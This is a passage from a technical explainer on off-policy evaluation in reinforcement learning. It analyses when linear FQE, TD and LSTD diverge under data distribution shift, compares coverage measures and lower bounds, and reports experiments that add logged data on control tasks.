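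This second failure depends on which features represent the function class. An invertible linear transformation of the features preserves the class and the eigenvalues of M, but it can change the eigenvalues of A. If the new features have Σcov = I, then A becomes I − M in the new coordinates. When every eigenvalue of M has magnitude less than 1, every eigenvalue of I − M has a positive real part. TD with these features therefore converges at a small enough learning rate whenever FQE does.

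A similar explanation applies to Baird's example, where FQE converges but TD does not. Wu and colleagues proved that TD converges whenever the feature vectors of different state-action pairs are orthogonal. Giving each of Baird's seven states its own feature would meet that condition, and the features could still represent any set of state values.

If TD converges for some learning rate, then for any fixed t, partially fitted FQE also converges when its learning rate α is small enough. The largest α that works can shrink to zero as t grows, so the guarantee does not extend to FQE, and holding targets fixed for longer, as a target network does, can destabilise learning.

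The account also covers redundant features, for which Σcov has no inverse. The system then has a solution for every reward function if and only if A has the same rank as Σcov, a condition that Wu and colleagues call rank invariance. On-policy data always satisfy it, and they used this to show that on-policy TD is stable even with redundant features, a case that the 1997 theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy had excluded.

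### Why on-policy data are safe

Eigenvalues show whether a particular problem is stable, but on-policy data guarantee stability in advance. The argument uses the stationary distribution μ of the evaluation policy, which is its long-run distribution over state-action pairs. If a pair has distribution μ, the next pair under the evaluation policy has distribution μ as well. Define the size of a function f by

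‖f‖μ = √(average of f(s, a)² under μ)

Now apply the Bellman operator to two functions f and g. The rewards cancel, as they did for a table, and with h = f − g,

‖T^π f − T^π g‖μ² = γ² average of (E[h(s′, a′)])² ≤ γ² average of h(s′, a′)² = γ² ‖h‖μ²

The inequality holds because the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. The last equality holds because the next pair also has distribution μ. The Bellman operator therefore multiplies distances in this norm by at most γ. This proof appears in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima* (2019).

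Regression weights errors by how often each input appears in the data, so if the data follow μ, it uses the same norm. For a linear class, the regression residual is perpendicular to the class, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. By Pythagoras, the fitted function has a norm no larger than the target's, so regression never increases the distance between two functions. Each FQE round therefore multiplies distances by at most γ, and the spectral radius of M is at most γ.

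TD benefits from the same contraction. A lemma in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) compares the average update g with the direction from the current weights θ to the fixed point θ̄:

(θ̄ − θ)·g ≥ (1 − γ) × (squared distance between the two value estimates)

The right-hand side is positive unless the estimates already agree, so the average update points at least partly towards the fixed point. A small enough step then brings the weights closer to it.

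Off-policy regression uses a different norm, in which the Bellman operator need not shrink distances. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, call this a norm mismatch and use density ratios to correct it. In the two-state example with zero rewards and γ = 0.9, let all records come from state 1, while the stationary distribution is entirely on state 2:

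| Stage | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Size in the data norm | Size in the stationary norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After the Bellman operator | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After regression | 1.8 and 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Each step is harmless in one norm but enlarges the estimates in the other, so neither norm shrinks over the whole round.

Even when these two norms differ, the projected operator may still contract in a third. *On Generalized Bellman Equations and Temporal-Difference Learning* (2017) gives an example of a projected operator that contracts in another norm but not in the projection norm. For stable linear FQE, the Lyapunov matrix X defines a suitable norm, √(vᵀXv), where v is the rescaled weight error. Perdomo and colleagues' argument shows that each round multiplies this quantity by at most √(1 − 1/‖X‖). The spectral-radius condition is therefore equivalent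 to contraction in some norm, and under on-policy sampling, one such norm is known without computing M.

Restrictions on the transitions can also make TD converge on off-policy data. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) proves that linear TD(0) converges if the chains of the behaviour and evaluation policies are both reversible and have the same structure, and the discount factor meets a certain condition. In a reversible chain, the long-run flow between any two states is equal in both directions. The result does not contradict the two-state counterexample, because neither chain in that example's evaluation problem needs to return from state 2 to state 1.

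### Why Bellman completeness makes the mismatch harmless

On-policy data are safe because they make regression use the right norm, but under Bellman completeness any norm works. T^π f is in F whenever f is, so the nearest function in F to T^π f is T^π f itself, whichever frequencies define the distance. With unlimited data that cover every feature direction, regression returns T^π f exactly, so each round simply applies T^π.

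FQE then converges to Q^π from any start, as it does with a table. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for repeated application of T^π from its contraction in the maximum norm. The data distribution affects neither the limit nor the guaranteed rate.

In a table, each pair has its own feature, so Σcov is a diagonal matrix of data frequencies. Σcr contains the same frequencies multiplied by the transition probabilities under the evaluation policy. Multiplying by Σcov⁻¹ cancels the frequencies and leaves M = γP^π, where P^π is the matrix of these probabilities. Every row of P^π sums to 1, so its spectral radius is 1 and that of M is γ.

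With other complete features, M is usually smaller than P^π, but Wang and colleagues show that M acts on the estimates in the same way. Completeness guarantees that, for any weights x, some weights x′ reproduce the expected next estimate exactly at every state-action pair. Regression finds x′, so no estimate can exceed the largest previous one, even before discounting.

The data distribution still affects the sampling error. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under completeness, the powers of W satisfy ‖Wʲ‖ ≤ ℓγʲ, where ℓ is the leverage defined above. For a table, ℓ is 1 divided by the square root of the rarest pair's share of the data, so rarer pairs raise the bound. If that share is 1%, ℓ is 10, and at γ = 0.9 the rounds of FQE together can multiply an error by at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, however many there are.

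A mild enough distribution shift also implies stability, even without completeness. Perdomo and colleagues constructed stable problems that violate each of these conditions, so neither condition is necessary.

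## How the degree of shift governs divergence

How mild a shift must be for FQE to converge depends on the features and the discount factor. In the two-state example with features 1 and 2, the share p of records from state 1 expresses the degree of shift, because the evaluation policy spends every step after the first in state 2. The growth factor γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p) changes smoothly with p, but 100 rounds of FQE turn small differences in it into enormous differences in the result. An initial error of 1 develops as follows:

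| Share of records from state 1 | Growth factor at γ = 0.9 | Error after 100 rounds at γ = 0.9 | Error after 100 rounds at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.905 | 0.00004 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.953 | 0.008 | 111 |
| 30% | 0.987 | 0.27 | 3,800 |
| 35% | 1.007 | 2.0 | 27,000 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 2,200 | 30 million |
| 90% | 1.52 | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 × 10²² |

Setting the growth factor to 1 gives the threshold:

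p = 4(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ)

At γ = 0.9, the estimate diverges once more than 1/3 of the records come from state 1. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is only about 4%, and at GLUCOSE's discount factor of 0.67, it is almost 80%.

The threshold falls because records from state 2 reduce the weight less as γ approaches 1. Before the learning rate is applied, a TD step on a record from state 1 raises a positive weight w by (2γ − 1)w, and a step on a record from state 2 lowers it by 4(1 − γ)w. At γ = 0.9 these amounts are 0.8w and 0.4w, so two records from state 2 offset one from state 1. At γ = 0.99 they are 0.98w and 0.04w, so it takes about 25 records from state 2 to offset one from state 1.

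Close to the threshold, it is hard to tell from a short run whether the estimate will converge. At γ = 0.9, an initial error of 1 shrinks only to 0.88 after 100 rounds if 33% of the records come from state 1, and grows only to 1.31 if 34% do, even though the first estimate will eventually converge and the second will grow without limit.

### Density ratios

The share p is specific to this example. A more general but crude measure compares the two policies one action at a time. Let K be the largest ratio of an action's probability under the evaluation policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. Weighting a whole history means multiplying the probability ratios for each of its decisions. For n histories of H decisions, Jiang and Xie bound the resulting error by the largest possible return times a quantity of order √(Kᴴ/n). Over 24 decisions, Kᴴ is 2.6 if K is 1.04, but 16.8 million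 if K is 2.

The density ratio of a state-action pair compares how often the pair occurs under the two policies, so it does not necessarily grow with the length of the histories. In the coin-toss problem from the first section, the largest density ratio is 2 regardless of the number of decisions.

The density ratio does not determine whether FQE diverges. If the evaluation policy starts in state 1 of the two-state example and γ is 0.9, state 2 receives 90% of its discounted visits. At the divergence threshold, two thirds of the records come from state 2, so the largest density ratio is 0.9/0.667 = 1.35. In the lopsided dataset from the first section, the ratio was 90, yet FQE converged both with a table and with a single feature. The density ratio does not depend on the features, which determine how a change in one estimate affects the others.

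The largest ratio can also exaggerate the importance of a rare pair. If a pair receives 0.1% of the evaluation policy's visits and 0.001% of the records, its ratio is 100, although it contributes little to the policy's value. Averaging the squared ratio over the data reduces this problem because the rare pair adds only 0.1 to the average. For the lopsided dataset, the average is 82. When values are stored in a table, this average is the coverage measure in the LSTD error bound that Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) derive in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*.

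### A limit on one step of shift

A measure for linear FQE should compare features rather than individual pairs. Let Σnext be the average of φ(s′, a′) φ(s′, a′)ᵀ over the records, where a′ again comes from the evaluation policy. The spectral constant C is the smallest number for which every weight vector v satisfies

average of [φ(s′, a′)·v]² ≤ C × average of [φ(s, a)·v]²

In matrix terms, CΣcov − Σnext has no negative eigenvalue, so an estimate's mean square over the next pairs is at most C times its mean square over the recorded ones. C equals 1 if the data follow the evaluation policy's stationary distribution. It is at most K if no pair is more than K times as common among the next pairs as among the recorded ones. Calculating C requires only the recorded transitions and the evaluation policy's next actions, whereas the density ratio depends on how often that policy visits each pair in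 the long run.

Wang and colleagues proved that FQE evaluates a policy accurately from a moderate number of records if the class is realizable, the data cover the features of the starting states, and C is below 1/γ². The convergence argument is short. Let v be the error in the weights before a round and v′ the error after it. The rewards cancel, so φ(s, a)·v′ is the least-squares fit to γφ(s′, a′)·v. A least-squares fit cannot have a larger mean square than its targets, and therefore

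average of [φ(s, a)·v′]² ≤ γ² × average of [φ(s′, a′)·v]² ≤ γ²C × average of [φ(s, a)·v]²

Each round multiplies the root-mean-square error on the data by at most γ√C, so the error shrinks to zero if C < 1/γ². The same inequality gives every eigenvalue of A = Σcov − γΣcr a positive real part, so averaged TD also converges for a small enough learning rate.

The factor γ√C acts as a discount factor adjusted for shift. According to Perdomo and colleagues, sampling errors in the rewards grow by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − γ√C) over all rounds of FQE, and errors in the estimated transitions grow by at most about the square of that. In the two-state example, Σnext is 4 because every record leads to state 2, and C is 4/(4 − 3p). If 20% of the records come from state 1 (p = 0.2) and γ = 0.9, C is 1.18 and γ√C is 0.976. Reward errors then grow by a factor of at most about 42, compared with 10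 for on-policy data.

The condition C < 1/γ² is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees convergence for p below 4(1 − γ²)/3, which is less than the true threshold:

| Discount factor γ | C must be below | Share from state 1 that the condition allows | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.23 | 73% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 1.020 | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.27% | 0.40% |

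At γ = 0.9, FQE converges for shares between 25% and 33% even though C exceeds the limit. C depends on the size of the next features but not on how they relate to the current ones. For example, if every recorded state has a feature value of 1 and leads with equal probability to a state with a value of 10 or −10, C is 100. But the average product of current and next features is zero, so M is zero and FQE reaches its fixed point in one round.

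Kolter's 2011 condition, which Perdomo and colleagues include in their comparison, accounts for this relation but does not involve the discount factor. With one feature, it requires that Σcr be no larger in magnitude than Σcov. The condition holds in the example with features 10 and −10, where C is far above its limit. In the two-state example, it holds only if no records come from state 1.

### Small local differences in reversible chains

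For some processes, domain knowledge about individual transitions is enough to limit the one-step shift. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* gives a condition based on such knowledge for reversible chains, in which the long-run flow between any two states is equal in both directions. The transition ratio for two neighbouring states i and j is the probability of moving from i to j divided by the probability of moving back. In a reversible chain, this ratio equals the long-run frequency of j divided by that of i.

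Let c be the largest factor by which any transition ratio differs between the chains of the behaviour and evaluation policies. If both chains allow the same transitions and the features are linearly independent, TD(0) with suitably decreasing learning rates converges with probability 1 whenever

γ < 2/(c + 1)

With on-policy data, c is 1, so the condition allows every γ below 1. If c is 2, γ must be below 0.67. If γ is 0.9, c must be below 1.22, and if γ is 0.99, c must be below 1.02.

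These limits are strict for each pair of neighbours but allow large differences across the whole chain. Suppose 50 states lie in a row and every transition ratio differs between the two chains by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction. The frequency of the last state relative to the first then differs by a factor of 1.2⁴⁹, or about 7,600, yet TD still converges at γ = 0.9.

The proof compares how often each state appears in the data with how often it appears one step later under the evaluation policy. For neighbouring states in a reversible chain, the transition ratios convert one frequency into the other, so no state can be more than c times as common one step later, which means C is at most c. Since 2/γ − 1 never exceeds 1/γ², C is below 1/γ² whenever c satisfies the paper's condition, so FQE converges too.

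A modeller can bound c without knowing either long-run distribution, which makes it useful in practice. In a random walk on a graph, the probability of each move is proportional to the weight of the edge it follows. If each edge weight differs by at most 10% (a factor of 1.1), c stays below 1.21 and convergence holds for γ up to about 0.905.

The limit on γ can be relaxed when more is known about the specific problem. Suppose the evaluation policy's walk along a line moves right twice as often as left, and the behaviour policy's walk does so three times as often. Then c is 1.5, and the general condition requires γ below 0.80, but a calculation specific to this walk allows γ up to 0.86. In the paper's numerical experiments, the matrix condition underlying the proof permitted discount factors significantly above even the specific limit.

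### What LSTD needs from the data

LSTD solves for the weights directly, so it needs a different measure of coverage. One candidate uses the mean feature φ̄ that the evaluation policy encounters, with later visits discounted:

linear coverage = φ̄ᵀ Σcov⁻¹ φ̄

Linear coverage is large if the mean feature φ̄ points in a direction that the data rarely contain. It stays finite even if individual pairs are missing from the data, as long as the recorded features can together represent φ̄. If all records in the two-state example come from state 1, the density ratio for state 2 is infinite. But at γ = 0.9 the mean feature is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, so linear coverage is only 1.9²/1 = 3.61.

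Amortila and colleagues explain that guarantees based on this measure generally rely on Bellman completeness. Without it, linear coverage misses how regression distorts the relation between current and next features. They therefore replace the true sequence of features with the one that a linear model fitted to the data would predict. The model's matrix is B = (Σcov⁻¹Σcr)ᵀ, which gives the best linear prediction of the next feature vector from the current one. Starting from the mean initial feature φ₀, the predicted discounted mean is

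φ̃ = (1 − γ)(φ₀ + γBφ₀ + γ²B²φ₀ + …)

and feature-dynamics coverage is φ̃ᵀ Σcov⁻¹ φ̃. With 20% of the records from state 1, the linear model predicts the features 1, 1.06, 1.12 and so on, although the true sequence is 1, 2, 2 and so on. The predicted mean is 2.13 rather than 1.9.

Since γB is the transpose of M, the series converges for every φ₀ exactly when FQE converges from every start. LSTD does not require this, and the general definition needs only an invertible A:

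feature-dynamics coverage = (1 − γ)² φ₀ᵀ A⁻¹ Σcov A⁻ᵀ φ₀

Amortila and colleagues prove that, with n records and probability 1 − δ, LSTD's error in J(π) is at most of order

V/(1 − γ) × √(feature-dynamics coverage × log(1/δ)/n)

plus terms that shrink faster with n. V is the largest possible return. The leading term does not depend on the number of features.

At γ = 0.9, with state 1 as the starting state, the measures compare as follows:

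| Share from state 1 | Largest density ratio | C | Linear coverage | Feature-dynamics coverage | FQE growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| 33⅓% | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.20 | Infinite | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 3.08 | 2.78 | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| 100% | Infinite | 4.00 | 3.61 | 0.02 | 1.80 |

Only feature-dynamics coverage identifies the share at which LSTD fails. It also shows that more shift can make LSTD more accurate. With 7,700 records and random rewards of +1 or −1, LSTD's typical error is about 0.13 when 20% of the records come from state 1, but 0.019 when 90% do. At 20%, the upward push from state 1 and the downward pull from state 2 nearly cancel, so A is only 0.16 and small errors in the average rewards change the solution a lot. At 90%, the push dominates and A is −0.68. This large imbalance makes FQE diverge,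 but it helps LSTD estimate the weight precisely. The advantage depends on realizability, because when all records come from state 1, LSTD's estimate for state 2 rests entirely on the assumption that its value is twice that of state 1.

Earlier analyses used the smallest singular value of A, which changes with the units of the features and doesn't account for where the evaluation policy starts. Feature-dynamics coverage is independent of the units and includes only errors that affect the starting value. Amortila and colleagues show that this coverage can be arbitrarily smaller than the corresponding quantity in the bound of Perdomo and colleagues. Under Bellman completeness, the linear model predicts the mean next feature exactly, and feature-dynamics coverage reduces to linear coverage.

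### Well-covered features can still require exponentially many records

LSTD's success where FQE diverges raises the question of whether a better algorithm could always recover the value from realizable features and well-spread data. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that no algorithm can. They considered problems that end after H decisions, with separate weights for each stage, and made two generous assumptions:

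- The Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, not only that of the evaluation policy.
- The data cover all d feature directions equally at every stage. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of Σcov has its largest possible value, 1/d.

Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ records to estimate the value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. Supervised learning, which corresponds to H = 1, needs only a moderate number under the same assumptions.

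With d = 8 and H = 10, each stage of the construction has four ordinary states and one special state, and there are two actions. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next stage's special state, and the second leads to the next stage's ordinary state with the same number. From a special state, both actions lead to the next stage's special state. The evaluation policy starts in the special state of stage 1, but the data contain only ordinary states, with all of these states and both actions equally common.

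Each ordinary state has its own feature for each action, which gives eight features. The special state's feature vector is half the sum of the four vectors for the first action, so it also has length 1. If all four ordinary states have the value x under the first action, the special state has the value (x + x + x + x)/2 = 2x, because values are linear in the features.

Now suppose that the ordinary states of stage 10 give a reward of +1 or −1 with mean r, and that all earlier ordinary states give no reward. Working backwards, the values are:

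| Stage | Ordinary state, first action | Special state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | r | 2r |
| 9 | 2r | 4r |
| 8 | 4r | 8r |
| … | … | … |
| 1 | 512r | 1,024r |

The first action leads from an ordinary state to the next special state, so it takes on that state's doubled value, and linearity doubles it again. The special states give whatever rewards make these values correct, but the logged data don't include those rewards.

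If r is 0, the evaluation policy's value is 0, and if r is 1/1,024, it is 1. The data in the two cases differ only in the final rewards, which are +1 with probability 50% in the first case and about 50.05% in the second. The random error in an average of n such rewards is about 1/√n, so detecting a difference of 1/1,024 takes about 1,024² records from the last stage, or roughly a million. With 24 decisions, it takes about 280 trillion, although the problem has only 120 states. A single record from the special starting state would distinguish the two cases, because its reward is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

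FQE does not diverge in this problem. Each stage depends only on later ones, so all eigenvalues of the iteration matrix are 0 and FQE finishes after ten rounds with an unbiased estimate. However, errors grow temporarily. Perdomo and colleagues measure this growth with the Lyapunov matrix X, whose norm here is at least 4⁹, or about 262,000. Their guarantees for FQE and LSTD still apply, but they require an enormous number of records. The amplification comes from the problem rather than from FQE, since every algorithm must infer the starting value from the same weak signal.

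C is also directly related to the amplification. Wang, Foster and Kakade define a constant Cₕ for each stage. They bound the squared error of stage-by-stage least squares by the product C₁C₂…C_H times a term that is polynomial in d and H and shrinks as the data grow. If each constant is 1 + 1/H, the product stays below 2.72 for any number of stages. In the construction, each constant is at least 4, so the product exceeds a million after ten stages. Discounting would multiply the squared error by γ² per stage, which explains why an infinite sequence of decisions is safe when C < 1/γ².

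### When no amount of data is enough

Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) adapted the lower bound to discounted problems in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*. Their result is stronger in one respect because two states are enough to make the answer impossible to determine, even from infinitely many records, as Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The features are bounded and Σcov has full rank.

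The previous section gave an example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. All its data come from state 1, with the feature γ, and the unknown reward is in state 2, with the feature 1. Σcov is then γ² and Σnext is 1, so C is 1/γ². No guarantee based on C alone can therefore use a weaker condition than C < 1/γ². At γ = 0.9, this limit is about 1.235. FQE can solve realizable problems with C just below the limit, but no algorithm can solve the example, where C equals it. LSTD can solve some problems with C far above the limit, such as the two-state example with features 1 and 2, but establishing this requires more information than C.

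### When the data cover every reachable state

In both constructions above, the evaluation policy visits states that the data lack. A condition called concentrability rules this out by requiring the data to include every state-action pair that any policy can reach, with a bounded density ratio. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that concentrability and realizability together would not be a sufficient remedy, and Foster and colleagues proved it.

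Their assumptions are again generous. The density ratio is at most 16 for every policy at every step, there are two actions, and the function class contains two candidates, one of which is the true Q-function of every policy. Even so, the number of records any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to S^(1/3), where S is the number of states. Their theorem is about choosing a good policy, but they note that the construction extends to policy evaluation and linear function approximation.

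The construction has one starting state, many intermediate states and a few final states that repeat forever. Taking the second action at the start leads to a random state from an unknown subset of the intermediate states, here called the reachable ones. Reachable states lead to a final state X or to Y. Unreachable ones lead to Z or to Y. X pays 1 per step and Y pays 0. The data contain all intermediate states equally often but never include Z, which concentrability permits because no policy can reach it. Two cases are then hard to tell apart:

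| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability that a reachable state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability that an unreachable state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z, absent from the data | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recorded moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the second action at γ = 0.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

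The total counts of moves to X, Y and Z are the same in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires seeing individual intermediate states more than once to learn which outcomes occur together, and such repetitions are rare when there are many states. The function values don't help because all intermediate states have the same value within each case.

Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable states, one could read the answer directly from the proportion that led to X. Adding unreachable states, which are irrelevant to the evaluation policy, obscures that proportion.

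LSTD fails here even with infinite data. In case 1 at γ = 0.9, with the linear class spanned by the two candidate functions, moving the weights from the first candidate to the second raises the estimate for every intermediate state by 2.25. The targets stay the same for reachable states and rise by 4.5 for unreachable ones. The resulting errors are +2.25 in the reachable half of the states and −2.25 in the unreachable half, so they cancel in the average that LSTD uses, and A is singular. A method that treats each state separately can still find the answer from enough data, because concentrability guarantees that a finite problem is identifiable.

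Unreachable states may seem artificial, so Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound for data that a mixture of policies could have produced. The number of records required is then at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(K/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)), where K ≥ 64 is the upper limit on the density ratio. All states in this construction are reachable, but the data over-represent those that are rare at the relevant step.

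### Assumptions that restore efficient evaluation

The lower bounds concern the worst problem that satisfies their assumptions. They are consistent with LSTD's guarantee, which applies to any realizable problem with moderate feature-dynamics coverage, because in the hard problems this coverage is very large or A is singular. Realizability, evenly spread features and a bounded density ratio do not rule out either case, so a general guarantee needs a further assumption.

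One option is to limit the shift by requiring C < 1/γ² in discounted problems, or a bounded product of the constants Cₕ over a fixed number of stages. This works with realizability alone but excludes many diverse datasets.

Value learning can tolerate more shift under Bellman completeness. In the construction with ordinary and special states, completeness fails because the class contains functions that give the four ordinary states of a stage different values. The Bellman operator then uses the next special state to assign the previous one a value that need not equal half the sum of the ordinary values. Completeness would require the linear relations between states to hold at every round of bootstrapping, which would prevent errors from doubling at each stage. Wang, Foster and Kakade note that, under completeness, a polynomial number of records suffices if the data cover all feature directions.

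A stronger coverage condition can replace completeness. Xie and Jiang's algorithm BVFT needs only realizability from its function class, but it requires that no transition lead to a state with probability more than K times that state's share of the data. If some transition leads to a state with certainty, that state's share must be at least 1/K, so K must be at least the number of such states. Foster and colleagues conclude from their lower bound that the coverage requirement cannot be relaxed substantially.

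Deterministic transitions also help when concentrability holds. A single record shows the only possible next state, so an algorithm that directly minimises the error in the Bellman equation succeeds with realizability alone. The construction with reachable and unreachable states therefore depends on random transitions.

Some methods assume, in addition to realizability and concentrability, a second function class that contains the density ratios. The number of records they need grows with the complexity of that class. In the construction of Foster and colleagues, the density ratio is zero for unreachable states and positive for reachable ones, so without prior knowledge the class must contain a candidate for every possible division of the intermediate states into reachable and unreachable. The number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of states, S, so the number of records needed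 again depends on S, which the added assumption was meant to prevent.

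## Experiments that vary the logged data

For linear estimates, the iteration matrix M determines whether FQE converges, but theory alone cannot determine M for a walking robot with learned features. Wang and colleagues tested this by fixing the evaluation policy and its features and varying only the data.

### A simulation with random features

Wang and colleagues began with a noise-free simulation and an exactly realizable function class. Each transition had 100 features for the current state-action pair and 100 for the next, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. They also chose the true weights at random and set each reward so that the Bellman equation held exactly. With γ = 0.99, they ran 100 rounds of FQE on 100 or 200 transitions and repeated each experiment 100 times.

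The average error grew exponentially in both cases, but much more slowly with 200 transitions. The norm of Mᵏ followed almost the same curve, as the error formula predicts when there is no noise.

Wang and colleagues consider the coverage sufficient in both cases, but it is thin in the first. With as many features as transitions, the smallest eigenvalue of Σcov is typically around 0.0001, compared with an average eigenvalue of 1. With 200 transitions, the smallest is about 0.09. When the number of transitions N is well above the number of features d, the spectral radius of M is roughly γ√(d/(N − d)) by random-matrix theory. This gives 0.57 for 400 transitions and 0.99 for 200, which is close enough to 1 that some of the random draws should diverge and dominate the average.

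The current and next features are independent here, so their average product approaches zero as the dataset grows. More transitions would therefore eliminate this divergence, unlike the one in the two-state example. In real tasks, successive states resemble each other, so the average product does not approach zero.

### Adding data to a million on-policy records

The main experiment used six standard control tasks. In CartPole the policy balances a pole on a cart, in MountainCar it drives a weak car up a hill, and in Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d it makes a simulated robot run. For each task, Wang and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

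1. They trained a policy and a value network by ordinary online reinforcement learning. The final policy became the evaluation policy, and the outputs of the network's last hidden layer became the features.
2. They collected one million samples with the evaluation policy. To these they added 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour, or one million from one of four weaker policies saved earlier in training.
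3. They ran linear FQE and LSTD on each mixture and compared the estimates with the true values of 100 states that the evaluation policy visits.

The whole process was repeated five times. The network's estimate is a weighted sum of its last-layer outputs, so those outputs, used as features, should be able to represent the evaluation policy's Q-function closely.

LSTD's root-mean-square error rose on all four robot tasks as random data were added:

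| Task | Average true value | Evaluation policy's data only | + 0.5 million random | + 1 million random | + 2 million random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The error grew from 4% to 20% of the average true value on Walker2d, and from 0.7% to 5% on Hopper. The increase on HalfCheetah could be due to chance, because the last figure has a standard deviation of 21.3 across the five repetitions.

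LSTD does not iterate, so these errors are not divergence. If the features could represent the true values exactly and the system were well conditioned, two million extra records should not have made the estimates worse. The features are probably less accurate in the states that random behaviour reaches, because online training concentrated on the states its own policies visited. LSTD then has to compromise between fitting the randomly reached states and fitting the ones that matter for the evaluation policy.

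FQE also became less accurate as random data were added, and with data from weaker policies some of its errors were enormous. The policies below are in order of their total reward, from the best to the worst:

| Task | Policy 1 added | Policy 2 added | Policy 3 added | Policy 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| CartPole | 6.6 | >1,000 | 9.2 | 15.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35.5 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 86.3 |
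| Hopper | 36.2 | 35.5 | 165 | >1,000 |
| MountainCar | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | >1,000 |
| Walker2d | 121 | >1,000 | 43.5 | >1,000 |

Nine of the 24 errors exceed 1,000. In CartPole and MountainCar, no true value can exceed 100 in magnitude at γ = 0.99, so errors of that size are a clear sign of divergence. In some runs, Wang and colleagues saw the error grow exponentially from round to round.

They also tested whether the estimates were accurate enough to tell the evaluation policy from the weaker one. The error was smaller than the difference between the two policies' values in only five of the 24 cases: all four on HalfCheetah and one on MountainCar. This test is somewhat harsh because it uses the errors of individual states, which can partly cancel in a policy's average value, though cancellation is very unlikely to correct errors of more than 1,000. On Hopper, the first two "weaker" policies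 had slightly higher discounted values than the evaluation policy.

Both methods penalised large weights. For all these results, Wang and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁸, and reported the one that gave the smallest error against the true values. The choice of strength mattered a great deal once the data included random trajectories. An analyst with only the logged data would not have the true values, so they would have to guess the strength and could get much larger errors.

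### Why more data can hurt

Every mixture still contained the original million records, which were enough for a good estimate on their own. But regression counts every record equally, so adding two million random records reduces the evaluation policy's share of the data from 100% to a third. The regression then fits the weights mainly to the added records.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, a million records from state 2 give a growth factor of 0.99, and FQE converges. Adding only 100,000 records from state 1 raises the factor to 1.014, and FQE diverges.

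In the control tasks, the added records can also create new gaps in coverage. If random behaviour tips a robot over halfway through a step, the target for that record depends on the value of the action that the evaluation policy would take in the tilted position. The random data contain the position but perhaps not that action, and the evaluation policy's own data may not contain the position. Bootstrapping then uses an extrapolated value, and the regression spreads the error in that value to other states.

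Standard measures of shift can miss this. At least a third of every mixture came from the evaluation policy, so no state-action pair was more than three times as common in that policy's data as in the mixture. Wang and colleagues note that importance weighting with the correct weights would therefore work well here. They consider the setting unrealistically favourable because real datasets would rarely contain so many trajectories from the evaluation policy.

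The errors do not rise steadily as the added policy gets worse. On Walker2d, they exceed 1,000 with the second policy, fall to 43.5 with the third and exceed 1,000 again with the fourth. One reason is that M contains no rewards. The table ranks policies by total reward, but stability depends on which features the data contain and which features follow those under the evaluation policy. A bad policy can therefore supply data that keep the estimates from growing.

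Chance also affects the results. Each entry averages five repetitions, so a single diverging run can push it above 1,000, and near the threshold a small change in the spectral radius determines whether a run diverges. To isolate the effect of the data, Wang and colleagues held the policy and features fixed and ran FQE on random subsets, each a tenth of the dataset. The estimates still varied widely, and they generally varied more when more data had been added.

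### Frozen features and linear fits

Because the features stay fixed while FQE runs, the experiment separates the effect of the data from the effect of learning a representation. It shows that features good enough to represent a policy's values can still make FQE unstable under a distribution shift that would count as mild when measured by density ratios. Wang and colleagues conclude that their features probably lack a property like Bellman completeness, which online training does not optimize for.

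The problem also occurred when the test used random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs, instead of features from neural networks. The random Fourier features were tuned to work reasonably well on the evaluation policy's own data, but adding random trajectories again generally made FQE worse.

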